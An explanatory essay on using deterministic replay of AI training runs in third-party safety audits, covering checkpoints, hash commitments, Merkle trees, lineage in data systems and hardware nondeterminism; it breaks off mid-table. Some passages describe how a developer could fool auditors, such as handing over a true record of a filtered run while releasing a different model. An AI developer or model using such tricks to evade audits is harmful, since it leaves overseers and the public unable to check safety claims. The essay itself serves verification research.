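# Deterministic replay of AI training runs as evidence for safety audits

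## What a training run is and what an audit would check

Deterministic replay means running a recorded computation again from its recorded inputs to reproduce its output. Data-processing systems use it to rebuild results lost in a crash, working from lineage, the record of which inputs and operations produced each output. AI governance researchers have proposed doing something similar with the training of large AI models, to check what the company that trains a model (the developer) claims about how it did so and how safe the result is. If someone outside the company (the auditor) could re-run the training from the developer's records and get the same model, the auditor could check some of those claims without relying on the developer's word.

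### One training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps.

In each step the training program takes a batch, which is a group of examples from the training data, and runs the model on it. It then computes the loss, a single number for how bad the predictions were. For a language model this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next, averaged over the batch. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Next comes the gradient, which has one entry per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Last, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, moves every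 weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the move. Large runs commonly use something more elaborate, such as Adam, an optimizer that also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Those averages are the optimizer state, and they carry over from step to step just as the weights do.

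Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so the order of the training examples can affect the final model. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts w · x, the loss is (w · x − y)², the learning rate is 0.05 and w starts at 1. There are two training examples: A, with x = 2 and y = 6, and B, with x = 1 and y = 5. Training on A first moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, and B then moves it to 2.12. Training on B first moves the weight from 1 to 1.4, and A then moves it to 2.04. The final weights differ even though the data and settings are the same, because the gradient at the second step depends on the weight after the first. Reproducing a model therefore requires knowing the order of the training data as well as its contents.

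Step 1,000 can't start until step 999 has finished, so developers speed up training by splitting the work inside each step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In the basic arrangement, called data-parallel training, every GPU (the kind of chip that does most of this work) holds a copy of the same weights and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. With 256 GPUs and a batch of 1,024 text passages, each GPU would take 4. The GPUs then average their gradients over the network and all apply the same update, so their copies of the weights match again before the next step. The order in which the GPUs add up their gradients can change the last digits of the average, because the hardware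 rounds every intermediate result. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers also split the weights into pieces, called shards, and spread them over the chips.

In pretraining, the first stage of a run, the model learns to predict text from a very large, general collection. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions. It continues from the pretrained weights with more selective material, such as example answers, ratings and tasks with a reward for success.

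### What the record holds

An auditor needs a training record to repeat any part of a training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask the developer for the training data in order, the training code, a series of checkpoints, and all the settings: the choice of model, optimizer and loss function, the random seeds, and possibly details of the hardware and software.

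A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step of training, and developers save them routinely. For a replay, the copy has to include the optimizer state, as Shavit points out for Adam, because two runs with the same weights but different running averages would update the weights differently at the next step. Checkpoints let an auditor replay part of a run without repeating everything before it. Starting from the checkpoint at step 5,000, for example, the auditor can run steps 5,001 to 5,100 and compare the result with the checkpoint at step 5,100. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists the materials released for Open-1B, a small open model, which include the complete pretraining dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

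A training run uses random numbers to set the starting weights and, usually, to shuffle the data. These numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence every time, so the developer can record one short number instead of billions of random draws.

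An auditor would also use hashes to check whether the developer has edited the record since the run. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer can publish the hash of a training record today and keep the record itself secret. When the developer hands over the record a year later, the auditor computes the hash again, and it won't match the published one if the record was edited in between. Cryptographers call such a published hash a commitment.

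To check a single hash of the whole record, an auditor needs the whole record. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one checkpoint without seeing the others. For a record of eight checkpoints, the developer hashes each one to get eight hashes, called leaves, then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair to get four. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, the root. Changing any checkpoint changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root, so publishing the root commits the developer to all eight checkpoints. To show the auditor only checkpoint 3, the developer hands it over with three more hashes: the leaf for checkpoint 4, the joint hash of checkpoints 1 and 2, and the joint hash of checkpoints 5 to 8. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the record. A record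 with about a million entries needs 20, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) combines these pieces for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, when a client pays an outside provider to do it. During training, the provider saves checkpoints and builds a Merkle tree and a hash chain, a list in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. When training ends, the provider seals both, and the auditor acknowledges the seal. The provider learns which steps the auditor will check only after this acknowledgment. The auditor then restores a sealed checkpoint, reruns the training from there, and compares the state at each step with the sealed record. The order of events matters because a provider that cheated has to commit to its record before it knows where the auditor will look.

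### What a safety audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance, which differ largely in how much the auditor takes on trust.

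In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level of audit to be the peak of existing practice. An audit at this level typically takes a few weeks. The auditors query the model, interview key staff and read what the company gives them, including "attestations about training processes". They take the company's statements "largely at face value". At the second level, the auditors see samples of training logs and parts of the training data and draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they cannot detect a training run that the company has not disclosed. Cryptographic "proof of training" first appears at the third level. Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible, but thought it could become so in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

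Outside evaluators have been getting more access during 2026. The clearest case of relying on a developer's own account is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers, working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, relied solely on the internal version of the report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. One reason it gives is that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Its examples of commercially sensitive information are compute and training information, which make up almost all of a training record.

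The deeper access has expanded what evaluators can see more than what everyone else can check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative. Even an auditor with an employee's access reads logs and documents that the developer's staff and systems wrote. Seeing more of them makes a false account harder to keep up, but does not by itself let the auditor independently confirm that a log describes what happened. Choi and colleagues made this complaint about training data in 2023. An auditor who knows what went into a model can aim tests much better, for instance at skills the data would have taught, but a developer that reports its own data could falsify the report.

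### Claims about process and claims about behaviour

An auditor might check two kinds of claims. A process claim is about how the developer trained the model, such as "we left all texts on writing software exploits out of the training data". It concerns past events that left files behind. A behaviour claim is about what the trained model will or will not do, such as "the model will not write a working exploit for a user who asks for one". It covers every request that anyone might make, most of which nobody has tried.

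Shavit lists what a verifier could learn by monitoring training. Most of the items describe the training process, such as the total amount of computing, whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks, and what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own outputs). The list also includes the finished model's scores on agreed tests, which are evidence about behaviour.

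Developers' own safety arguments mix claims about how a model behaves with claims that rest on how it was trained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out part of its case as numbered claims about misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend. One claim, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, is about behaviour and its effects. Another is that the specific training processes behind the models are somewhat unlikely to have produced misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. That conclusion is about the models' dispositions, but it is based on how the company trained them, so an auditor who could verify the training would at least have verified the argument's premise.

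### The argument for replay

The case for using replay in a safety audit comes down to five premises.

1. The record suffices to re-run the training. It has to hold everything that affected the weights: the data in order, the code, the settings, the seeds, the checkpoints with their optimizer state, and any change that an engineer made by hand while the run was under way.

2. The re-run matches. An auditor who starts from one recorded checkpoint and follows the record arrives at the next recorded checkpoint, either bit for bit or within a tolerance small enough to mean something.

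3. The record belongs to the run that made the released model. A developer has many models at any time. Brundage and colleagues mention multiple checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models and versions for particular customers. The auditor has to tie the record to the weights that people actually use.

4. An auditor can afford enough of the replay, and the developer allows it. Repeating a whole run takes about as much computing as the original did, and repeating even a part of it takes data and weights that the developer guards as trade secrets.

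5. What the replay confirms bears on the safety claim. A successful replay establishes something about where a set of weights came from. The claim under audit has to be about that, or has to follow from it with the help of other evidence.

Three of these premises answer objections Shavit raised when he explained why a verifier could not simply rerun the whole training and compare the results. Hardware noise makes repeated runs of the same training diverge, which is a problem for the match. The developer might also construct a second, false record that leads to the same weights, which is a problem for the tie between the record and the run. The other two obstacles, the cost of computing and the developer's unwillingness to reveal its data, weights and settings, affect what an auditor can afford and obtain.

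A replay that matches the training record doesn't show that the record belongs to the released model. A developer could train two models, one on filtered data and one on the full dataset, then give the auditor a perfect record of the filtered run and release the other model. The replay would match to the last bit, but the auditor would learn nothing about the model the public is using. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the same distinction in a reinforcement learning experiment, where the verifier replays each recorded action in the simulated environment and recomputes the hash chain. Passing both checks establishes that nobody altered the stored record afterwards and that the environment regenerates it from the recorded seeds and actions, but not that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

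## How analytics systems rebuild lost outputs

Engineers used replay before anyone proposed auditing AI with it. Companies that process very large datasets spread the work over hundreds or thousands of machines, and in a cluster that size, machines fail all the time. Restarting a whole job after each failure would be wasteful, so engineers built systems that re-run only the computations whose outputs were lost. These systems show what replay needs in the easy case, where everyone involved is honest.

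### Lineage

The standard example is counting words. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, use it to introduce the system that Google built for such jobs. The programmer writes two functions. Map takes one document and emits a pair (word, 1) for every word in it. Reduce takes all the pairs for one word and adds up the ones. Suppose there are three short documents, each on its own machine:

- Document 1: "the cat saw the dog"
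- Document 2: "the dog ran"
- Document 3: "a cat ran"

Map turns document 2 into (the, 1), (dog, 1) and (ran, 1). One reduce task handles words starting with a to m and outputs (a, 1), (cat, 2) and (dog, 2). Another handles words starting with n to z and outputs (ran, 2), (saw, 1) and (the, 3).

The lineage of this job is a list of triples, each made up of some inputs, an operation and an output. One triple is document 2, map, (dog, 1). Another has the (dog, 1) pairs from documents 1 and 2 as its inputs, reduce as its operation and (dog, 2) as its output. Logothetis, De and Yocum (2012), in *Scalable Lineage Capture for Debugging DISC Analytics*, write a triple as (I′, P, o), where I′ is the set of inputs that operation P read to produce output o. Replay works only if running P on I′ alone produces o again, but I′ doesn't have to be the smallest such set. For some operations, their system,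 Newt, links an output to every input in the same group that had arrived by the time the output was produced.

Coarse lineage tracks whole files and jobs, such as which three files went into the word count and which file came out. Fine lineage tracks individual records, as in the triples above. A system can capture fine lineage eagerly, while the job runs, or lazily, by keeping only coarse lineage and re-running the job with more detailed logging if somebody later asks a question. Newt captures it eagerly. On a standard set of benchmark queries, Logothetis and colleagues found that this made jobs take 12 to 49 percent longer and that the lineage took up space equal to 34 to 69 percent of the output. Lazy capture adds much less overhead during the run, but its answers are right only if the re-run does what the original did.

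By this classification, the training record an auditor would get is coarse lineage meant for lazy use. An auditor who wants the gradient at some step between two checkpoints has to recompute it.

With fine lineage, a user can trace in either direction. Tracing backward from (dog, 2) leads to documents 1 and 2, which helps the user find the input responsible when a result looks wrong. Tracing forward from document 2 leads to the counts for "the", "dog" and "ran", which are the results that are suspect if document 2 is corrupt.

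### Re-running only what went missing

Suppose the machine with document 2 fails after running map, but before the reduce tasks have fetched the resulting pairs. Those pairs were on the failed machine's own disk, so MapReduce has another machine read a copy of document 2 from the shared file system and run map on it again. It doesn't rerun map on documents 1 and 3. It also doesn't repeat any finished reduce task, because reduce tasks write their results to the shared file system. Dean and Ghemawat describe a job during which network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines at a time for several minutes. MapReduce reran the missing work on other machines, and the job finished.

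Spark, a later system, keeps intermediate results in memory so that programs can reuse them quickly, but when a machine fails, the results in its memory are lost. *Resilient Distributed Datasets* (Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2012) describes how Spark recovers them. A resilient distributed dataset, or RDD, is a read-only collection of records, split into partitions on different machines. A program can create one only by applying a deterministic operation to stored data or to another RDD. Spark logs these operations instead of copying the data. When a partition is lost, Spark repeats the operations that produced it on the data it was derived from.

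How much work this takes depends on how the datasets feed each other. In a narrow dependency, each partition of the earlier dataset feeds at most one partition of the later one. Map creates a narrow dependency, since document 2 feeds only document 2's pairs. In a wide dependency, one earlier partition can feed many later ones. Adding up the counts creates a wide dependency, since document 2's pairs go to both halves of the alphabet. To rebuild the lost counts for n to z, Spark needs pairs from all three documents. It keeps those pairs on the machines that made them, so most of them are often still there. But in a long series of wide dependencies, a single dead machine may have held a piece of every earlier dataset, and Spark may have to repeat the entire computation.

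Zaharia and colleagues therefore suggest checkpoints for long chains. Their example is PageRank, which scores web pages by repeatedly passing each page's score along its links. Every round adds a stage to the lineage, so saving the scores occasionally can be worthwhile. The table of links doesn't need to be saved, because Spark can rebuild it from the input file in one short step.

They also tested recovery from a machine failure by running k-means, a method that sorts data points into clusters over many rounds, on 100 gigabytes of data across 75 machines. A normal round took about 58 seconds. When they killed one machine at the start of the sixth round, that round took 80 seconds, and later rounds took about 58 again. The lineage used to rebuild the lost data took up less than 10 kilobytes.

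That result is impressive, but the data had very short lineage. Spark rebuilt the lost input points by re-reading the input file. The same paper has an example much closer to AI training, a small classifier that learns by gradient descent. Its data points form an RDD, but its weights are an ordinary variable in the program that directs the cluster, so Spark can use lineage to rebuild the training data but not the weights.

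### Replaying the bad inputs, or everything else

Newt uses lineage for debugging as well as recovery. In selective replay, the user traces a suspicious output back to the inputs that produced it and re-runs the job on only those inputs. If the count for "dog" looks wrong, the user re-runs the job on only documents 1 and 2. De's thesis *Newt* (2012) reports that replaying individual outputs of a word count took 0.3 percent of the original running time.

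Running documents 1 and 2 through the whole program gives the correct count for dog, 2, but it also gives cat 1 and ran 1, which are wrong because document 3 is missing. Logothetis and colleagues solve this with filters. During a replay, each operation drops any input outside the trace, so reduce receives only the "dog" pairs. Without the filters, a job with two or more operations of this kind in a row might fail to reproduce even the output the user asked for.

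In exclusive replay, the user instead re-runs the job on everything except the bad inputs. Without document 2, the word count gives "a" 1, "cat" 2, "dog" 1, "ran" 1, "saw" 1, "the" 2. Three of the six counts change. Logothetis and colleagues used exclusive replay on a program that assembles a genome from short fragments of DNA, after DNA from other organisms had contaminated the input. They traced poor outputs back to their inputs, re-ran the assembly without those inputs, and got a significantly better genome.

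### When the re-run comes out differently

These methods assume that an operation gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Spark's definition of an RDD includes this assumption. Even Spark's random sampling operation stores a seed for each partition so that a re-run draws the same records. Newt can record the lineage of a nondeterministic operation, but it can accurately replay only deterministic ones.

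According to Dean and Ghemawat, if the map and reduce functions are deterministic, a MapReduce job gives the same output, however many machines fail, as one machine running the whole program in sequence without a fault. If the functions aren't deterministic, each reduce task's output still matches some fault-free run of the program, but two reduce tasks may match different runs.

Suppose map picks one word at random from each document instead of emitting all of them. It picks "dog" from document 2, and the a-to-m task reads that word. Then the machine fails, and its replacement reruns map on document 2 and picks "ran", which the n-to-z task reads. The final output counts both words, though a run without a failure would have counted only one of them.

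Spark had a defect of this type that could occur even without a deliberately random function. A common operation called repartition assigns rows to partitions in turn, so a row's partition depends on the order in which the rows arrive, and that order can change between attempts. Apache Spark's bug report SPARK-51756, from 2025, gives an example with four rows. A task sends row t3 to partition 1 and row t4 to partition 2. One worker reads partition 1 and finishes. Then a machine fails and Spark repeats the task, but the rows arrive in the opposite order, so t3 goes to partition 2. The worker waiting for partition 2 also receives t3, so the result contains t3 twice and is missing t4.

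The original report of the defect, Apache Spark's SPARK-23207, includes a short program that generates a million different numbers, repartitions them twice, kills one of its own processes along the way, and counts the distinct numbers at the end. The program returned 931,532 without reporting an error, although nearly 7 percent of the numbers were missing.

The first repair, by Jiang in *Shuffle+Repartition on a DataFrame could lead to incorrect answers*, sorted the rows before distributing them, so that their order of arrival no longer mattered. This made repartitioning slower, but the test program now returned a million. According to Apache Spark's SPARK-47520, however, the error came back in jobs that add up decimal numbers before repartitioning. After a failure, Spark fetched the numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding and altered the total by a single bit. Because the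 sort relied on a hash of each row, that one bit was enough to change the order of the rows. They then landed in different partitions, and went missing or appeared twice.

Gradient averages in a training run can vary for the same reason.

Spark's developers have since stopped relying on sorting alone. *Enable checksum based indeterminate shuffle retry by default* (Huang, 2026) describes the behaviour from version 4.2 onward. Spark computes a checksum of each task's output, a short number that changes when the data does. When it repeats a task, it compares the new checksum with the original. If they differ, Spark re-runs every later stage that used the output, or stops the job with an error if it can't.

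Another option is to record whatever varied. In *Lineage Stash*, Wang, Liagouris and colleagues (2019) argue that data processing functions are usually deterministic and that variation comes mostly from the order of events. Their system logs the order in which each process handled its inputs. After a crash, it feeds the process the same inputs in the same order, which restores exactly the same state. The log can be small because it doesn't need to contain the data.

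### How a training run differs

A training run can be written as lineage too. The operation is the training step. Its inputs are the current state (the weights and the optimizer state) and the next batch, and its output is the next state:

state_(t+1) = step(state_t, batch_t)

Each output in the word count depends on a few inputs, and the pieces are largely independent. Training is harder to rebuild this way because it is a single chain of steps, each of which needs the entire result of the previous one.

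Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and the developer loses the final weights. If the checkpoint from step 99,000 survives, rebuilding the model takes 1,000 steps, or 1 percent of the run. If the latest surviving checkpoint is from step 60,000, it takes 40,000 steps. With only the lineage and no checkpoints, the developer would have to start from the random initial weights. Training steps have to run one after another, whereas a cluster that loses the word pairs from 40,000 documents can split the documents among its machines and recompute the pairs in parallel.

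If all the checkpoints still exist, an auditor can replay many stretches of the run in parallel. This puts the auditor in a better position than a developer whose disk has failed.

Tracing stops being useful because a backward trace from almost any weight in the final model leads to every batch in the run, and a forward trace from any batch leads to every later state. Both traces are correct, but neither narrows the search, and narrowing it was the reason for keeping fine-grained lineage.

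Exclusive replay also loses its main advantage in training, because an example's contribution can't simply be subtracted from the result. Document 2 can be removed from the word count without re-running the job, by subtracting its pairs from the totals, which lowers the count for "the" from 3 to 2. The one-weight model from the previous section starts at 1, moves to 1.8 after example A and then to 2.12 after example B. Subtracting A's contribution of 0.8 would leave 1.32, but training on B alone gives 1.4, because B adds 0.4 to the starting weight and only 0.32 after A. Removing an early example changes the effect of every later one, so re-running training without some of the data means repeating everything from the point where that data first appeared.

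### Recovery and audit

Developers' success at restarting crashed runs from checkpoints is only weak evidence that training can be replayed, because recovery requires much less than replay. Wang and colleagues point out that a system which restarts from a checkpoint, without a log of the order of events, reaches a "consistent but possibly different state". That is usually fine for a developer. All the later steps build on the new weights, so the run never mixes two versions of its earlier results as Spark did, and a model that differs slightly from the one the crashed machines would have produced is just as usable. The developer also has no copy of that other model to compare it with.

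In an audit, the original output still exists, and the auditor re-runs the computation to compare the new output with it. A re-run that produces a usable model different from the recorded one does not help the auditor.

Recovery systems also rely on their records being accurate. Lineage Stash is designed for the fail-stop model, in which a faulty machine halts rather than continuing to run and sending out false data. Logothetis and colleagues likewise require each operation to report its complete lineage, and Newt uses whatever lineage it receives. This is reasonable when the same organisation writes the record and depends on it, since a false record would mislead only that organisation. But if somebody changed the stored copy of document 2 to "the cow ran" before a recovery, the system would rebuild that part of the word count with one more "cow" and one fewer "dog", and nothing in the lineage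 would look wrong.

Checksums detect only accidental changes, because a developer that can rewrite the record can also recompute the checksums. Even a published commitment can't expose a record that was already false when the developer committed to it.

When two checksums differ, Spark can re-run everything downstream without identifying the cause, because any consistent result is acceptable. But an auditor whose replay ends at slightly different weights has to find out whether the hardware rounded some sums differently or the developer trained on something that isn't in the record.

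## Why repeating a training run gives different numbers

The second premise of the case for replay is that the re-run matches the original. This can fail even when the developer is honest, because running the same code twice on the same data with the same seed can produce two different models. Most of the causes involve how computers round numbers.

### Rounding depends on the order of a sum

Computers store a neural network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits, and FP16 keeps about three. After every addition, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold, so (a + b) + c and (a + c) + b can give different results.

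*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of adding a = 10.02, b = 13.1628132 and c = 0.2. Neighbouring FP32 numbers in this range are about 0.0000019 apart, so the chip has to round the total to either 23.3828125 or 23.3828144.

- Adding a and b first gives 23.1828136. Adding c gives 23.3828136, which is closer to 23.3828144.
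- Adding a and c first gives 10.2200003, after a little rounding. Adding b gives a total exactly halfway between the two candidates, and the rule for ties picks 23.3828125.

The two totals differ only in the last bit. Suppose the program then converts them to FP16, where the nearest available numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625. The totals happen to lie right at the boundary between rounding down and rounding up, so one becomes 23.375 and the other 23.390625, making the gap about 8,000 times as wide. Training programs make such conversions constantly because the shorter formats are faster.

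A small number can also vanish when added to a much larger one. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP32: adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

### Additions inside one GPU

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, which consists of many long sums. A GPU splits this work into blocks and computes many of them at the same time. If several blocks contribute to one sum, the GPU combines their partial results. The last bits of the sum stay the same from run to run as long as the GPU always combines these results in the same order.

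When a GPU uses atomic additions, their order can vary between runs. Each block of threads adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the hardware guarantees only that no addition gets lost. Qiang and colleagues trace the problem in language-model training to attention, the part of the model that relates each word to the others. Hundreds of processing units can hold contributions to the same gradient entries, and FlashAttention, a widely used program for this step, by default adds these contributions in whatever order the units finish. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the total, so two runs on the same GPU with the same inputs can produce different gradients.

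Other operations are less likely to vary between runs. According to Qiang and colleagues, a matrix multiplication varies only if the program splits a single sum among several blocks, which is rarely necessary with large training batches. Normalisation usually keeps each sum inside one block, and operations that handle each number separately have no sum to reorder.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) looks at running a finished model, which involves no gradients. It found true randomness only in atomic additions, and only in a few programs that unpack compressed weights. Other mismatches on identical hardware occurred because the two computations added their numbers in different orders. That is encouraging for replay, since an auditor can copy an order that somebody chose but not one that depended on chance.

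Runs can also differ in which kernels they use. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and libraries contain many kernels for the same operation. Some training frameworks try several and keep the fastest, a feature called autotuning. If a different kernel is fastest in the next run, the order of the additions may change. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists autotuning alongside atomic additions as a source of variation that the frameworks' own documentation acknowledges.

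### Getting the same bits on a different GPU

Frameworks usually have a deterministic mode that avoids these problems, so a computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. *OPEN-1B* distinguishes this determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different kinds of hardware too. A deterministic mode might be enough for an auditor with the same GPUs and software as the developer, but an auditor with other hardware needs bitwise reproducibility, which that mode doesn't provide.

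One reason is that libraries choose kernels according to the GPU's design and the shape of the matrices, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. One GPU's kernel might split a sum into four pieces and another's into eight. The shape of the matrices depends on the batch size, so an auditor who processes fewer passages at a time to fit them on a smaller machine may get a different kernel even on the same type of GPU.

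Even the same kernel can give different numbers on different generations of NVIDIA GPUs, because their tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, round intermediate results differently. NVIDIA hasn't officially documented how this rounding works. *Hawkeye* (2026) classes it as a hardware cause, and the order of operations as a software cause. An auditor can control the order of operations by rewriting the software, but can't change how the chip rounds.

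Chips also differ in how they compute a × b + c. Some programs use a single instruction, fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end. Others multiply, round, add and round again. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so the fused version gives 0.0088. The separate version first rounds the product to 5.61 and gives 0.01. Compilers, which translate code into a chip's instructions, choose between the two versions differently for different hardware.

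Numbers very close to zero cause another difference. FP32 stores numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, called subnormal numbers, with reduced precision. Computing with them is slow, so Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

Random numbers can differ too, even with the same seed. *OPEN-1B* reports that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed because each has its own generator. Srivastava and colleagues found differences even among NVIDIA GPUs. Five types produced identical random integers when generating up to 40,960 at once, but one of the older types produced different integers at 40,961, and a second type did at 69,633. This happens because the generator divides large requests among parallel units, and the division depends on the GPU.

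Different random numbers disrupt a replay more than rounding differences do. Dropout, for example, uses random numbers to choose which of a network's values to switch off at each training step. If the auditor's GPU switches off different values, the replay diverges immediately.

### Adding up a whole cluster

When many GPUs train a model together, they add up their gradients. Four GPUs can pass a running total from one to the next, which gives ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄, or add in pairs, which gives (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). The two results can differ in the last bits.

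Changing the number of GPUs also regroups the sum. In the first section's example, 256 GPUs shared a batch of 1,024 passages, so each handled 4. An auditor with 128 GPUs would split the same passages into groups of 8, so each GPU would add up twice as many before the exchange. The Open-1B run summed at three levels: over small batches on one GPU, over the GPUs in one machine, and over the machines. An exact replay has to follow the original order at all three.

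The number of GPUs can change which passages go into a batch. *OPEN-1B* points out that conventional data loaders, the programs that feed training examples to the GPUs, give a different batch order when the number of workers changes. Suppose file A holds passages A1 to A4, file B holds B1 to B4, and each batch has four passages. With two workers reading one file each, the first batch is A1, A2, B1 and B2. With four workers reading half a file each, it's A1, A3, B1 and B3. An auditor who used a different number of workers would then train on different data at that step, even with the correct dataset and seed.

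Developers can't always keep the cluster the same for a whole run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. Their system divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand. When a GPU fails, its group stops and the others continue, so the step uses less data than planned. When the missing group returns, it contributes a gradient of zeros for one step while it loads the current weights.

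Salpekar and colleagues extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs and concluded that this has no significant effect on the quality of the final model. The developer also gains a lot of training time. But an auditor replaying the run would need to know which groups were missing at which steps, and leave them out at the same steps.

Small runs have complicated histories too. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, is unusually open about this. One of its training runs moved from one type of GPU to another and back, and resuming on a different type did not preserve the exact bits. Two other runs each had two processes continuing from the same checkpoint for about two days. Every saved state was "a valid continuation", but nobody could reproduce these runs bit for bit from their seeds.

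### Hardware that computes wrong values

A chip can also get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can come from manufacturing defects, ageing parts or, more rarely, radiation. Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers but cannot catch a mistake made during a calculation.

In a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to silent corruption or other numerical errors, 5.5 percent of the total. They traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, they found corruption in 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. Meta had earlier reported six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training, and Google estimated one such event every week or two. These figures cover only what somebody noticed, so the real rate is probably higher.

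Many errors would be hard to notice. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01 percent of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", which software often checks for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

The best evidence on how faulty hardware affects training comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine. When both machines in a pair trained the same language model from scratch, the loss was nearly identical but the weights drifted apart. One faulty machine exactly matched the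 healthy machine it was paired with until step 450, when its weights began to drift quickly.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately created faults in a healthy GPU, at a much higher rate than occurs in real clusters. Repeated runs had exactly the same weights when there were no faults. Faults in any of the model's matrix multiplications changed the weights, but the loss often stayed at its normal level.

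An undetected hardware error can make an accurate record fail to replay. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and one GPU computes a wrong gradient at step 450. The recorded data, code and seeds are all correct, and the checkpoint at step 500 is a true copy of the weights, including the effect of the error. An auditor who starts from step 400 on healthy hardware will arrive at different weights. Nothing in the record explains the difference, and from the mismatch alone the auditor can't rule out that the developer trained on something undisclosed at step 450. The next stretch can still match if the auditor restarts from the checkpoint at step 500.

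### How a last-bit difference grows

A tiny difference in the weights changes the next gradient, which changes the weights again. Whether the difference grows depends on the shape of the loss. One step of simple gradient descent multiplies a small gap between two copies of a one-weight model by

1 − η · h

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. In the first section's one-weight model, η is 0.05 and h is 8 for example A, so each step on A shrinks the gap to 0.6 of its size. Rounding errors die out in such a model.

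Large networks have many weights, and in some directions their loss curves downward, like the top of a hill, so h is negative. With h = −2, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps would make the gap almost 14,000 times as wide.

Real networks don't follow this formula for long, but they can be extremely sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier, copied it at some point in training, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both with the same data and random numbers. Changing a single weight at the very start led the copies to different solutions, and a blend of their weights had a higher loss than the losses of the two networks would suggest. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training. The distance between the copies still kept growing, though not exponentially.

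This suggests that an auditor who replays a short stretch from a late checkpoint should end up much closer to the recorded weights than one who restarts from random weights. This may not hold for large language models, because most of the experiments used small networks. In some of the language-model tests, longer pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable.

Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the GPU. They trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed, the same software and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type matched exactly, and runs on different types drifted apart. They also compared this drift with the effect of shuffling the training data differently:

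| What differed between the runs | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
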